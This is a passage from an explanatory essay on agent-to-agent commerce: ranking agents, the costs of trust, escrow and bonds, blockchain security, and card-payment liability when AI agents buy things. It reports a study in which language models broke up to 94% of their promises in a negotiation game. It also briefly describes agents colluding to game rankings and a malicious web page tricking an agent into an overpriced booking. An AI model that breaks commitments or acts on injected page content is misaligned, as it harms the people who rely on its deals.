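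ClawHub stayed open to new publishers, but its operator now decides which skills people can download. Email providers came to handle spam in much the same way. An ARD registry could add similar scans, but they would reveal less about a service agent than about a skill. A scanner can open a skill's package, while a service agent runs on its owner's computers and may behave well during a test and badly afterwards.

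### Ranking agents by how well they work

If descriptions are unreliable, agents can be ranked by their results instead. *Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) proposes AgentRank-UC, which combines how often other agents use an agent with how well it does the work. PageRank, Google's original method, uses public links between web pages. But only the two agents involved can see a deal between them, so AgentRank-UC needs agents to report their deals.

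At the end of each hour or day, an agent reports how often it called each of the other agents and for what kind of task. The report also includes how many calls succeeded and totals for quality, speed, cost and risk. The agent signs the report but leaves out what the agents said to each other. The agents it called may confirm the number of calls, and the ranker audits 1% to 5% of the reported relationships.

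The ranker turns the reports into two networks, one for usage and one for competence, and scores each agent in both, much as PageRank scores web pages. An agent's usage score x is high if heavily used agents call it often, and its competence score y is high if competent agents get good results from it. In each network, the ranker shares out a fraction of the total score among all agents in advance (1 − α for usage), so that newcomers don't start at zero. The final score is proportional to xᵖ × y¹⁻ᵖ, where p sets the weight of usage.

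When p is one half, an agent with a usage score of 0.16 and a competence score of 0.01 gets √(0.16 × 0.01) = 0.04, the same as an agent with 0.04 on both. A plain average would give the popular but less competent agent 0.085, more than twice the other agent's 0.04.

Krishanamachari and Rajesh tested the method on 100 simulated agents, including a group of five to ten mediocre ones that mostly called each other. These are averages over three types of task:

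| Ranking method | Colluders' share of total score | True competence of the top ten other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Usage only | 15.7% | 0.80 |
| AgentRank-UC | 11.7% | 0.83 |
| Competence only | 8.3% | 0.84 |
| Simple success rate | 6.7% | 0.88 |

AgentRank-UC reduced the colluders' share by about a quarter compared with usage alone. But their share still exceeded the 5% to 10% of agents they made up, and ranking by success rates without usage worked better. Krishanamachari and Rajesh reply that success rates do so well only because the simulation supplies plenty of accurate data, which a real network wouldn't. They may be right about the data, but this test doesn't support adding usage to the ranking.

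The bigger problem is that the simulated colluders called each other often but didn't lie about the results. Real colluders would report every call as a success. Audits might catch some of them, but two agents with the same owner can produce matching records of work that never happened. Another weakness is that the formula scales each caller's competence weights to add up to one, so an agent that calls only its partners gives them all its weight even if most of the calls fail.

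False identities also benefit from the head start for newcomers. Suppose α is 0.85, a common choice for PageRank, and the remaining 0.15 is split equally among all agents. Someone who adds 900 agents to a network of 100 gets 90% of that 0.15, or 13.5% of the total usage score, before any of them has done anything. The proposal would limit new identities at first and give more weight to verified ones, but then someone would again have to verify them.

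### Whether many rankers could share one index

An open network needs ranking because anyone can list a service, and the ranking has to be good because people will try to manipulate it. But the better a ranker is, the more assistants will use it, until it has the power over businesses that Google's search has over websites. Branscombe (2026) makes a similar point about Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) and its competitors in *The protocol proliferation problem*, that whoever controls how agents find services also influences which ones they find. Google's *Announcing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* says the agent ecosystem is best when it is "decentralized and open", and also promotes Google's own registry for businesses.

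The usual reply is to separate listings from ranking, as Bluesky does with its public stream of posts, so that many rankers can compete on one index. The index would be small enough to fit on a phone, since a million listings of 10 kilobytes each take up 10 gigabytes. It also doesn't need a central owner. AGNTCY, a Linux Foundation project that began at Cisco, links separately run directories so that a search can reach all of them.

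Agents could also make better use of several rankers than people do, because an assistant can query five in a second, while few people type the same search into five engines. Suppose the assistant considers only guesthouses that appear in the top ten of at least three rankers. A manipulator would then have to manipulate three rankers, and no single ranker could exclude an honest guesthouse.

However, a shared index contains only what sellers write about themselves, which is the least reliable evidence. Rankers also need to know how bookings turned out, and the largest ranker will have the most data on this. If one booking in 10,000 goes to a particular guesthouse, a ranker that sees 100,000 bookings a month gets data on about ten of its guests each month, while one that sees 100 bookings a month gets data on about one guest every eight years. Reports of outcomes, like those in AgentRank-UC,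 could be public too, but the largest ranker would give away more data than it received, so it has the same reason to refuse as the owner of a large messaging network. Krishanamachari and Rajesh expect their system to start inside marketplaces, where one operator can enforce the rules, and acknowledge that sharing reports between marketplaces would be harder.

ARD registries calculate their own scores, and the May draft sets no common scale, so a 95 from one may mean less than an 88 from another. A registry that merges results from several registries for an assistant therefore decides how to compare them, and could favour its own. An assistant can avoid this by querying each registry separately, but only if its developer builds it to do so.

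So far the registries hardly connect to one another. API Evangelist queried the four that existed in July and found that every referral led to another index run by the same operator. The "Public Agent Finder" that the specification uses as its example of an outside registry had no working address. These are early results, and a few more registries could quickly change them. But the companies that make assistants will mostly choose the rankers, and a company that runs both an assistant and a registry, as Google does, has little reason to send its users' searches to competitors.

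## Trust between strangers without an intermediary

Suppose the researcher's assistant has found the Porto guesthouse through an honest registry. The owner wants €90 in June for a night in September, and the assistant can't be sure that the room will be there. A booking platform makes the payment fairly safe because it sells five services besides the match:

- Screening. It checks that the guesthouse exists before listing it.
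- Memory. It keeps a record of how the owner treated earlier guests.
- Escrow. It holds the money until the guest has arrived. Airbnb, for example, normally pays hosts about a day after check-in.
- Insurance. It refunds or rehouses her if something goes wrong.
- Dispute settlement. It decides who is right when she and the owner disagree.

Separate firms could sell these services, but the services work better together because each settled dispute adds to the record, and a better record makes screening and insurance cheaper.

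### Whether cheap communication is enough

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist partly because using a market is costly. Someone has to find prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that the other side keeps them. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to do much of this at very low cost, but they don't conclude that intermediaries will disappear.

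In one example from Shahidi and colleagues, an agent could start negotiating in January 2026 over a rental for summer 2027, since negotiating takes it little effort. But if the tenant then pays a deposit, her money is at risk for a year and a half. When messages are easy to send, recipients also have more to screen, as employers have found with applications written by AI. Shahidi and colleagues expect online shops, which already struggle with fake listings, to add charges or limits.

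The chapter is less convincing when it lists identity checks and contract enforcement among the costs that agents will lower. Its remedies for false identities include log-ins, government IDs and iris scans, all of which someone has to issue. In another example, a job seeker's agent asks about maternity leave, and the employer's agent has committed not to hold the question against her. She can't see whether it keeps that commitment, so she needs someone she trusts to inspect the employer's agent.

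In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a published comment on the chapter, Rothschild favours an open web of agents but accepts that walled gardens persist because they lower risk for everyone involved. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes a trade-off between the work agents save and the new costs of verifying and governing them. One agent may depend on a language model, a wallet, a data supplier and a second agent, each controlled by someone else.

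If the platform charges the guesthouse 15% and the owner passes the whole saving on, a €90 room costs €76.50 when booked directly. If 15% of direct bookings fail and the guests lose their money, guests pay an average of €90 for each room they actually get. They would want a much lower failure rate, since a failed booking may also leave them with nowhere to sleep.

### When honesty pays

Economists have a standard condition for when a seller who could cheat will stay honest. Let π be her profit per period from honest trade, and G what she could take in one period by cheating, for example by selling a room that doesn't exist. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value to her today of receiving 1 next period, and is lower if she is impatient or may soon close. The chance that future customers learn of the cheating and stay away is p.

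An honest seller earns π now, and her later profits are worth δπ + δ²π + … = δπ/(1 − δ). A cheat takes G now but loses the later profits with probability p. Honesty therefore pays as long as

G ≤ π + pδπ/(1 − δ).

With π = 1 and δ = 0.9, later profits are worth 9.

| Case | Largest G at which honesty pays |
|---|---|
| All future customers learn of the cheating (p = 1) | 10 |
| The chance that they learn is one in five (p = 0.2) | 2.8 |
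| p = 1, but the seller may soon close (δ = 0.5) | 2 |
| p = 1, but for 0.5 she can return under a new name and at once win the same business | 1.5 |

In the last case, the cheat pays 0.5 for a new name instead of losing 9, so even a perfect record of what she did under her old name hardly matters. New names can be very cheap, and Xiong and colleagues found that false reviews in an open registry are too. Dues for newcomers, such as having to start with a small order, make it more expensive to start again under a new name.

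Agents could raise p, because they can report on every deal, while most people never write a review. But a rival's agents can write false complaints just as easily, so p rises only if customers can tell which reports to believe.

The seller's profit margin matters too. If the guesthouse makes €9 on a €90 booking and takes one booking per period, it is exactly at the limit when p = 1 and δ = 0.9. If it collects payment for ten bookings in advance, it could take €900, but the limit is still €90 because its profit per period is the same. A currency dealer who makes 9 cents on €90 would be safe only up to 90 cents. For this reason, reputation alone rarely protects large financial transactions.

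### Bonds and escrow

A bond, or stake, is a deposit that a seller loses if she cheats. If whoever holds the bond always detects cheating, a bond of B raises the limit by B. A seller with a limit of 2.8 needs a bond of 7.2 to reach 10, and a seller who can buy a new name for 0.5 needs a bond of 8.5. A newcomer can post a bond before she has any reputation.

However, the bond ties up capital. Ten prepaid bookings need a bond of about €900, the same amount as AgentValve's fee, but the guesthouse gets the bond back when it leaves. For a bank, which can earn a market return on its collateral, the cost may be under 1% a year, or less than €9. A guesthouse that borrows the money at 10% pays €90 a year. If it pledged the same €900 on five networks, it could cheat on all of them and lose the bond only once, so somebody has to keep track of the total it has pledged.

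Escrow ties up the buyer's money instead. The guest pays her €90 to a third party, who passes it on after she arrives, so the owner can no longer disappear with it. But the guest could sleep in the room and claim that it was never there. If the escrow pays out automatically on the date of the stay, the owner is tempted to cheat again. So someone has to find out whether the guest got the room. A program can check a calculation with a testable answer, but it can't check whether someone was given a room in Porto.

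Some escrow software works without a judge by taking a deposit from each side and returning the deposits only when both sides agree. This discourages outright theft, but whoever can better afford to lose the deposit can hold out for a discount.

### Promises that software enforces

Agents could also write contracts that a program carries out. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos et al., 2026) tested this in a board game. Two copies of the same model each had to cross a grid of red and blue squares, using a chip of the matching colour for each step. One started with red chips and the other with blue, so on many boards at least one player needed the other's chips. A player could promise to provide chips for the other's later steps, but nothing forced it to keep the promise.

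The six models failed to keep an average of 32% of these promises, ranging from 1% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Some failures were deliberate, while in others the player had run out of chips. When the players could first negotiate a contract that the game enforced by moving the chips automatically, their combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

Contracts in ordinary language did worse than programmed ones. The players' conversation served as the contract, and a separate model determined at each step whether it applied. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished in 46% of games with ordinary-language contracts, 61% with no contract and 79% with programmed contracts. The ordinary-language contracts covered about as many squares as the programmed ones, but players relied on them too much and made too few of the extra trades they needed.

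These are older models playing single games against copies of themselves, so the share of broken promises is weak evidence of how agents behave in late 2026. The benefit of enforcement is more likely to last. However, a separate model turned the negotiation into code, and the game had full information about every move, whereas a contract for a hotel room would need someone to supply the facts.

Wyse and colleagues also note that an agent's promises may be "cheap talk" because its owner can start and end it at will. The agent has no future profits to lose by breaking them, but its owner may, so records and bonds should belong to the owner.

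### Merchants who traded without a state

Medieval merchants faced a similar problem when they dealt with strangers from other cities, beyond the reach of their own courts. According to the traditional explanation, which Masten and Prufer (2014) describe, they relied on the law merchant, a body of customary rules that private judges applied.

Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, modelled how such a judge could keep merchants honest without any power to seize goods. They had in mind the Champagne fairs, where traders from much of Europe met in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. The system works like this:

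1. Before a deal, each merchant pays the judge a small fee to ask whether the other has an unpaid judgment against him.
2. They trade. If one cheats, the other can complain, but only if he paid for the enquiry.
3. The judge hears the case and may award damages.
4. If the cheat doesn't pay, the judge records this and tells anyone who asks. Other merchants then refuse to deal with him.

The second step gives merchants a reason to pay for the record even when they expect no trouble. In the numerical example above, a cheat whose future trade is worth 9 will pay any award up to 9 to keep that trade. A merchant needs to make only one enquiry per deal and doesn't have to know how a thousand others have behaved.

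The model shows that private judges could have supported trade, but the Champagne fairs are weak evidence that they did so alone, because the counts of Champagne provided officials who judged disputes there. Emily Kadens, a law professor at Northwestern University, calls the medieval law merchant a myth. In her account, merchants had little need for a special law because they had well-developed trading arrangements and local governments protected their legal rights.

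Avner Greif's *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (1993) describes a different solution among the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A trader in Old Cairo might send goods to Sicily and rely on an agent there to sell them and return the money. Greif concluded from letters preserved in a Cairo synagogue that the traders formed a coalition. They hired one another as agents, shared news in their letters and refused to employ anyone who had cheated a member. An agent who stole from one merchant could lose the business of all of them, which means a high p in the condition above.

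Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie disputed this in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (2012). They argued that none of Greif's examples showed such a coalition, and that the traders used courts to enforce their agreements. They accepted that some merchants had a looser web of trusted associates. Greif replied the same year that the courts had only a marginal role in disputes with overseas agents. The letters are incomplete, and a merchant who could sue may also have cared about his reputation, so courts and reputation probably both mattered.

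Even on the most favourable reading, neither case shows trust in a network that anyone can join under a new name. The law merchant relied on a shared record keeper, and the Maghribi traders relied on a closed group whose members couldn't easily change identity. A federation of approved hotels would resemble the Maghribi coalition. A network with a shared record keeper would be closer to an open one, because the record keeper doesn't have to choose members, match buyers with sellers or handle payments.

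But the record keeper also has to be honest, and the same condition applies. Suppose it earns 0.01 on each of 100,000 enquiries per period, has no costs and would lose all its customers if they caught it taking a bribe. With δ = 0.9, its business is worth 10,000, so it should refuse any smaller bribe. A record keeper with 1,000 enquiries per period has a business worth only 100. Traders therefore have a reason to prefer the largest record keeper, and competition may not last.

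### What trust costs when nobody is in charge

One possible solution is a blockchain, a record kept by many independent computers so that no single company can alter it. Budish (2025) argues in *Trust at Scale* that this security is very expensive when the record protects something valuable.

1. The system pays people to run the computers that keep the record. Anyone may join, so people add computers until their total cost equals the total payment.
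2. Someone who controls most of the computing power can rewrite recent entries, for example to spend the same money twice. To deter this, an attack must cost more than it would gain.
3. The cost of an attack depends on how much the honest computers spend, and that equals what the system pays them. The payments must therefore be large compared with what an attacker could gain.

Bitcoin adds entries to its record in blocks, about one every ten minutes. In Budish's main example, an attacker needs about 1.43 times the honest computers' power for 14 blocks. That costs as much as the honest computers spend on 20 blocks, so to deter the attack, the payment for each block must be at least 5% of what the attacker could gain.

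| Possible gain from an attack | Security cost per year | Cost per transaction |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $2.6 million | $0.025 |
| $1 million | $2.6 billion | $25 |
| $1 billion | $2.6 trillion | $25,000 |

The cost of protection rises in proportion to the attacker's possible gain. Protection against a $40 billion attack would cost about as much as the world produces in a year. These figures ignore the payments the attacker collects for new blocks, which would make an attack even cheaper.

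Most people keep their contracts partly because they could be sued, so one court system can protect a great many transactions without hearing a case about each. Budish estimates that the United States spends about $300 billion a year on police, prisons and courts, and that trust costs less than 0.1% of the value of transactions in the US financial system. A firm's brand or collateral also protects many sales at once.

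Securing a blockchain costs much less if attackers lose their equipment or deposits as well as their running costs. In an example using Bitcoin's figures, the cost falls about 2,500-fold. If an attack made Bitcoin collapse, miners' specialised machines would lose their value, but honest users would lose money too. Ethereum instead requires deposits from the computers that keep its record, and destroys the deposits of any that sign conflicting entries. An attacker with at least two thirds of all deposits could withdraw them before the system destroyed them. Budish expects that stopping such an attacker would require outside help, probably from the law.

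This is less of a problem for small purchases. If nobody could gain more than $1,000 by attacking a ledger, security would cost 2.5 cents per transaction. But the cost depends on what an attacker could take from the whole ledger, so a €90 booking on a ledger that also carries billion-dollar trades needs the same security as those trades.

Nakamoto Institute's *Money, Blockchains, and Social Scalability* argues that institutions that depend on local law or customs can serve fewer kinds of people, and that public blockchains let more strangers cooperate, though they waste a great deal of computing. This is a fair point about small international purchases, since a guest from Manchester who books a room in Portugal won't sue there over €90. But the blockchain can prove only that she paid, not whether she got the room.

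### Which transactions can do without an intermediary

Trust is easiest when the sum is small, software can check the result, and the parties expect to trade with each other again. If one of these conditions is weak, another can often make up for it.

| Transaction | Value | Who can check the result | Repetition | What makes it workable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather data, paid per request | €0.01 | Software, at once | Thousands of times | The buyer's own records |
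| A computing job with a testable answer | €50 | Software, at once | Occasional | Payment in stages, or software escrow |
| Weekly lunches for an office | €400 | The staff, the same day | Weekly | A small first order, then the buyer's own records |
| A night at the Porto guesthouse | €90 | The guest, on arrival | Perhaps never | Payment on arrival, or a shared record keeper |
| A used camera from a private seller | €600 | The buyer, though the seller may disagree | Never | Escrow with a judge |
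| A conference dinner, prepaid months ahead | €4,000 | The guests, months later | Perhaps yearly | A contract that a court will enforce, or insurance |

Weather data needs no intermediary because a seller who cheats a buyer risks losing that buyer's future business. If the seller makes 0.2 cents on each one-cent request and δ = 0.9, the buyer's business is worth 2 cents to the seller, which is more than the one cent it could steal. But the seller can still cheat each new buyer once, and a cent from each of a million agents comes to €10,000, so a shared list of known cheats would still help.

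Paying in stages can make a larger job safe. If a buyer splits €50 of computing into 50 equal parts and pays for each as it arrives, neither side risks more than €1. This doesn't work for goods such as a camera, which are useless if delivered only in part.

Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to catch on first in high-stakes markets such as housing and jobs, where people already hire someone to help. Rothschild suggests that, once firms have redesigned their work around agents, the gains may come from tiny, frequent transactions that would not be worth a person's time. Both could be right, because an agent can find a house while a lawyer and an escrow company handle the purchase. Rothschild's suggestion is the better guide to trade without an intermediary, since the typical x402 payment is already about a cent.

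The guesthouse is a borderline case, but replacing full prepayment with a smaller deposit can make it workable. Suppose the owner makes €9 on each booking, takes one booking at a time and has a δ of 0.9. Full prepayment of €90 is then safe only if future guests are certain to hear about any cheating. With a €20 deposit and the rest due on arrival, the owner earns more by being honest if there is at least a 14% chance that future guests hear about cheating. Winning the same business under a new name must also cost the owner at least €11.

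## Payment systems and liability for fraud

A guest who pays the Porto guesthouse by card already has some of the protection that a booking platform sells. If the room doesn't exist, she can ask her bank for a chargeback, which reverses the payment. This works between strangers because both banks have accepted the card network's rules about who bears a loss. But the networks wrote those rules for people who choose and pay for things themselves, and are only now adapting them to agents.

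### How card payments allocate losses

A card payment involves the cardholder, the bank that issued her card (the issuer), the merchant, and the merchant's bank (the acquirer). Suppose she disputes a $400 charge:

1. The issuer credits her account while it looks into the complaint.
2. Through the network, the issuer takes the $400 back from the acquirer.
3. The acquirer takes the $400 from the merchant, usually with a fee on top.
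4. The merchant accepts the loss or sends evidence, such as proof of delivery. If the banks can't agree, the network decides.

If the merchant has gone out of business, the acquirer bears the loss, so acquirers check merchants before they let them accept cards.

Who bears the loss from a disputed card payment depends on the complaint. If a thief used the cardholder's number online, the merchant normally loses the money, but the card issuer does if it confirmed the buyer's identity during the purchase. If the cardholder complains about the product, the merchant loses unless it can show that it supplied what she ordered. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), a law firm's analysis, raises the question of how a merchant can prove authorization when software placed the order. It predicts that merchants without an accepted form of proof will rely on their existing fraud filters,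 which block agents.

### Why an agent's purchase fits neither class

Card networks divide payments into two types. In a cardholder-initiated payment, the customer is present and approves that purchase. In a merchant-initiated payment, the merchant charges a stored card later, as a streaming service does every month. The merchant must supply a reference number from an earlier payment in which the customer proved her identity.

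The law firm FBT Gibbons points out that an agent's purchase may fit neither class. If a customer tells her agent to book a flight once the price falls to $400, she may be asleep when the agent books it, and so not present for the purchase. If she has never bought from that airline, the airline also has no earlier payment to refer to.

The usual identity check for online payments, 3-D Secure, also causes problems for agents. The card issuer can compare up to 150 details, such as the device and its location, and often approves the payment without asking the customer anything. An agent that runs in a data centre doesn't type like a person, so the issuer suspects fraud and may send a code to the customer's phone. The agent can't read the code, and the payment times out.

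One way around this is to ask the customer to approve every purchase. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet does this, usually with a fingerprint or face scan, according to *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide by Chargeflow, which sells chargeback software. OpenAI launched the wallet on 13 November 2026 for US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro. Approval makes the customer present for the purchase again, but the agent can't buy when a price falls while she is asleep.

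### What the four payment schemes prove

The main payment schemes are designed to use signed records in place of the person who is absent when an agent pays. Suppose a customer in Chicago wants to fly to Portland, Oregon, on 12 March for at most $450.

Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, her agent sends the airline a signature showing that Visa has approved the agent, an identity record linking the agent to a customer, and a second signature covering the payment details. The payment uses a token, which is a substitute card number. Visa's *Security and Trust* explains that each token works only for a particular authorised agent, and that agent purchases carry their own identifier so that banks can apply different risk rules.

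Mastercard's Agent Pay also gives each registered agent its own tokens and records what the buyer wanted before the sale. Merchants can recognise the agent through Web Bot Auth, the signature method that Cloudflare's engineers started. In March 2026 Mastercard and Google published Verifiable Intent, a format for linking a customer's identity and instruction to the agent's action in one tamper-resistant record.

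Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) focuses on the customer's instruction to the agent. As FBT Gibbons describes it, the customer signs an intent mandate with her limits, and a cart mandate fixes the flight and price the agent found. If a malicious web page tricks the agent into choosing a $900 flight, the cart won't match what she signed. Newer versions use a checkout mandate for the purchase details and a payment mandate for the amount, and they can also cover purchases made when she isn't present.

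The Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe limits the damage an agent can do. It uses a token that works only at one merchant and for one cart total, and the AI model never receives the card number. The seller remains responsible for refunds and chargebacks.

| Scheme | Who approves the agent | Use in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | Live purchases in Europe; open to merchants and developers |
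| Agent Pay | Mastercard | Live; Mastercard added new identity and control services in September |
| Agent Payments Protocol | Nobody centrally; merchants and payment companies decide whose mandates to accept | In development at the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards group; the Universal Commerce Protocol uses it for payments |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | No central register; sellers and their payment companies decide which assistants to connect | Runs merchants' own checkouts; OpenAI dropped its Instant Checkout in March |

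Much of this status information comes from Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026). Live purchases are still few. TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* reports that Visa's European programme had four merchants in July, including the travel site lastminute.com, and more than 30 card issuers. Visa says customers authenticated every purchase in the programme with passkeys, which replace passwords with a check on the user's device.

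These records can show only whether a purchase met the conditions the principal gave, not whether the agent understood her. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Goodwin, describes a ticket that meets every condition but leaves one hour between flights to clear customs and recheck bags, and every signature on that booking could be valid.

### What Visa and American Express promise

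Visa released its first rules for agent payments on 18 April 2026 (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026, *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*). Goodwin notes that companies offering agent payments must register with Visa, authenticate the customer's instruction, enforce its limits and keep records. According to Chargeflow's summary of the 24 October edition, instructions must have an expiry date, order confirmations must stay available for at least 120 days, and Visa may disqualify a provider.

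Rule 4.1.23.10 of that edition makes the cardholder responsible for whatever a registered provider's agent does, "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction" (quoted by TinyFish). The rules include no separate procedure for disputes about agents, so banks handle them under the ordinary dispute categories.

The clause is less absolute than it sounds. Visa's rules govern the banks in its network, so a cardholder's own duties come from her card agreement and the law. If she claims that she never authorised a registered agent's purchase, a bank can cite the clause, but it can't use a network rule to take away a legal right. Evidora's *Agentic Commerce, June 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports that Visa has confirmed its zero-liability promise covers purchases started by agents. The promise and the clause would be compatible if the promise covers purchases by thieves and the clause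 covers purchases by an agent the customer really sent, but a case between those two could be decided either way.

Mastercard's public transaction rules didn't mention agents in April, so FBT Gibbons had to infer the answer from older rules on stored cards and authentication. *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, from the payment processor Worldpay, similarly describes the division of losses among merchant, issuer and agent platform as largely unresolved once a dispute goes beyond plain fraud.

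American Express has gone furthest towards paying for agents' mistakes itself. In April 2026 it announced Agent Purchase Protection for US credit cards, as something it would offer in the future. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets out the conditions:

- The agent must be registered with American Express and use its developer kit.
- American Express must have received the instruction that the customer authenticated.
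- The purchase must differ from that instruction.
- The customer must first try to return the purchase, where that is possible.

The protection covers the full price and other reasonable charges that the error caused. But it may not cover an instruction such as "the best hotel", because nobody can check whether the agent followed it.

An American Express executive told Fortune (2026) that agents will improve, and that customers who trust them will spend more on the company's network. American Express can gain more from that spending than most banks because it often both issues the card and handles the merchant's side of the payment. It can also partly control the risk it is taking on, since it decides which agents receive payment credentials.

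### Purchases that a customer authorised but didn't want

US law protects customers better against thieves than against their own agents. Regulation E, which covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, defines an unauthorised transfer as one that somebody else starts without actual authority and that doesn't benefit the customer. If she reports a stolen card within two business days, she can lose at most $50. That limit can rise to $500 if she waits, and she can lose more if she doesn't report the transfers within 60 days of receiving her statement.

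These limits don't protect a customer against spending by someone she gave access to. If she lends her card to a friend, she is liable even if the friend overspends, until she tells the bank that the friend may no longer use it. Goodwin applies the same reasoning to AI agents. In an example from FBT Gibbons, an agent buys the wrong replacement filter at twice the price. The transfer probably counts as authorised because the customer let the agent shop, even though she never wanted that filter. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces Regulation E, hasn't said whether software counts as a person she gave access to.

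Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, gives her somewhat more grounds to dispute a payment. Here too, a payment counts as authorised if the person who made it had authority or reasonably appeared to have it. But she can also dispute charges for goods or services that she didn't accept or that the merchant didn't deliver as agreed. Goodwin expects that some customers will claim a delivery failure when they simply dislike what the agent chose, and that merchants will bear the loss in practice. Large merchants may be able to pass the loss on to the agent's provider by contract, but a guesthouse probably can't.

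Banks began to tighten their terms in the autumn. Faisal (2026) reports in *Wells Fargo's New Rule* that from 24 November Wells Fargo treats anything an agent does in a customer's account as the customer's act. 송 (2026) reports in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* that Citibank's new terms hold customers responsible even if someone hacks their agent. This is harder to defend than holding customers responsible for their agent's mistakes, because they never gave the hacker access. Customers can't waive their rights under the law behind Regulation E by contract, so Citibank may struggle to enforce the terms when an agent is hacked.

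A customer can also claim against the agent's maker. At a conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions (PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026)). This makes good economic sense. A $100,000 software fix that prevents 1,000 wrong bookings of $400 each would save $300,000 overall, but no single customer or airline would lose enough to justify paying for it. Only the maker can do so, and it has less reason to when others bear the losses. Under the terms of ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI doesn't fund refunds or chargebacks unless the law requires it.

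Liability under European law also depends on consent. In the EU and the UK, a bank must normally refund a payment that the customer didn't authorise, unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. If she agreed to let the agent pay and the purchase was within its mandate, she authorised it, even if the agent chose badly. The EU also requires strong authentication for most online payments, linked to a specific amount and payee. This protects her from unexpected charges but makes it difficult to approve a flight before the agent has chosen it.

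The European Commission proposed rules for AI agents that make purchases on 11 November 2026, in Article 26 of its Digital Fairness Act. According to Chargeflow's overview, customers could choose to confirm all, some or none of their purchases. If a provider is paid for proposing a contract, it would have to disclose the payment and get the customer's confirmation, even if the customer had chosen full autonomy. The European Parliament and the Council must still agree to the proposal, which wouldn't decide which bank or merchant bears a loss. The UK Treasury asked whether its payment rules on consent and liability need to change for agents, and had not published its response by mid-November.

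### The wrong $400 flight on three payment rails

Suppose the customer in Chicago tells her agent to book a flight to Portland, Oregon, but it buys a $400 non-refundable ticket to Portland, Maine. She notices a week later. The airline made no mistake, and no thief was involved.

| Payment rail | Who probably bears the $400 | What evidence matters |
|---|---|---|
| Visa credit card | The customer, if the airline can show that it sold the ticket the agent ordered; otherwise the airline | The order confirmation, the fare terms and her signed instruction |
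| American Express, with its protection in force | American Express | The authenticated instruction that names Oregon, and her attempt to cancel |
| Stablecoin through x402 | The customer, unless the airline or the agent's maker agrees to refund her | The payment record proves that she paid; her instruction matters only in a claim against the maker |

With Visa, she could say that she never authorised the payment. If the agent's provider is registered, her bank can cite the provider's records and rule 4.1.23.10 in response. She could instead say that the airline didn't deliver what she agreed to buy, but the airline can show that the agent ordered a ticket to Maine. Her signed instruction would prove the agent's mistake and support a claim against its maker, but it wouldn't prove that the airline did anything wrong. A bank might still side with her, and a small travel agency might not bother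 to contest a $400 claim.

The same instruction helps her with American Express, because the company promises to cover differences between what she asked for and what the agent bought. But if she had written only "Portland", American Express could reasonably argue that Maine matched her request. The company hasn't said publicly whether it would pay the whole claim itself or recover some of it from the merchant.

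x402 makes payment part of an ordinary web request. The seller's server replies with a price, the agent sends the request again with a signed payment authorisation, and a company called a facilitator submits the payment to a blockchain. The money is usually a stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep a fixed value, here one dollar. FBT Gibbons points out that x402 has no way to reverse the payment. The stablecoin's issuer may be able to freeze funds, but most issuers act only on a request from a court or the authorities, and a ticket to the wrong Portland wouldn't lead to one.

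If a thief instead takes over the agent and buys himself a ticket, who bears the loss depends partly on the payment system. On Visa's network, it is typically the bank that issued the card if the payment used an authenticated token, and the airline if the thief typed in the card number. American Express customers can use its ordinary fraud process. With x402, the customer still loses her $400. Chargebacks therefore matter at least as much for fraud as for mistakes.

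Acting quickly would help her on all three payment rails. US rules require airlines to let customers who book at least a week before departure either hold the fare for 24 hours or cancel within 24 hours without penalty. An agent that immediately sent her a plain summary of each booking, with the destination ("Portland, Maine") in the first line, would prevent many disputes without any new liability rule.

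### Whether the company that covers losses becomes a gatekeeper

Few people will let agents spend large sums until a company covers losses from fraud and mistakes. That company loses money on careless agents, so it will admit only agents it can check. If most customers and shops want this protection, an agent that fails the check can do little business, and the company becomes a gatekeeper.

Suppose a card company keeps $8 from each $400 flight and refunds every wrong booking. If an agent gets one booking in a hundred wrong, refunds cost an average of $4 per flight, leaving the card company $4. If it gets five in a hundred wrong, refunds cost $20 per flight and the card company loses $12. A dishonest agent and a dishonest merchant could also collude by staging a wrong purchase, letting the card company refund it and sharing the money.

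Merchants also have a reason to demand vetting. According to Chargeflow, a merchant in the US or EU can fall under Visa's monitoring programme if it has at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in a month and they reach 1.5% of its online Visa sales. If 0.6% of a shop's ordinary orders and 6% of its agent orders led to a report or dispute, the shop would reach the 1.5% threshold once agents placed one order in six. It could lose its ability to take cards because of agent orders, so it will want agents with a known record.

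The companies' behaviour fits the argument well. Visa and Mastercard register agents, and American Express gives credentials only to agents it has verified. Global News' *ChatGPT can now shop and pay on behalf of customers* reports that Visa's arrangement with OpenAI lets the agent pay only at approved retailers, so shops are vetted too. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, observes that the US banks now tightening their terms are building their own AI assistants.

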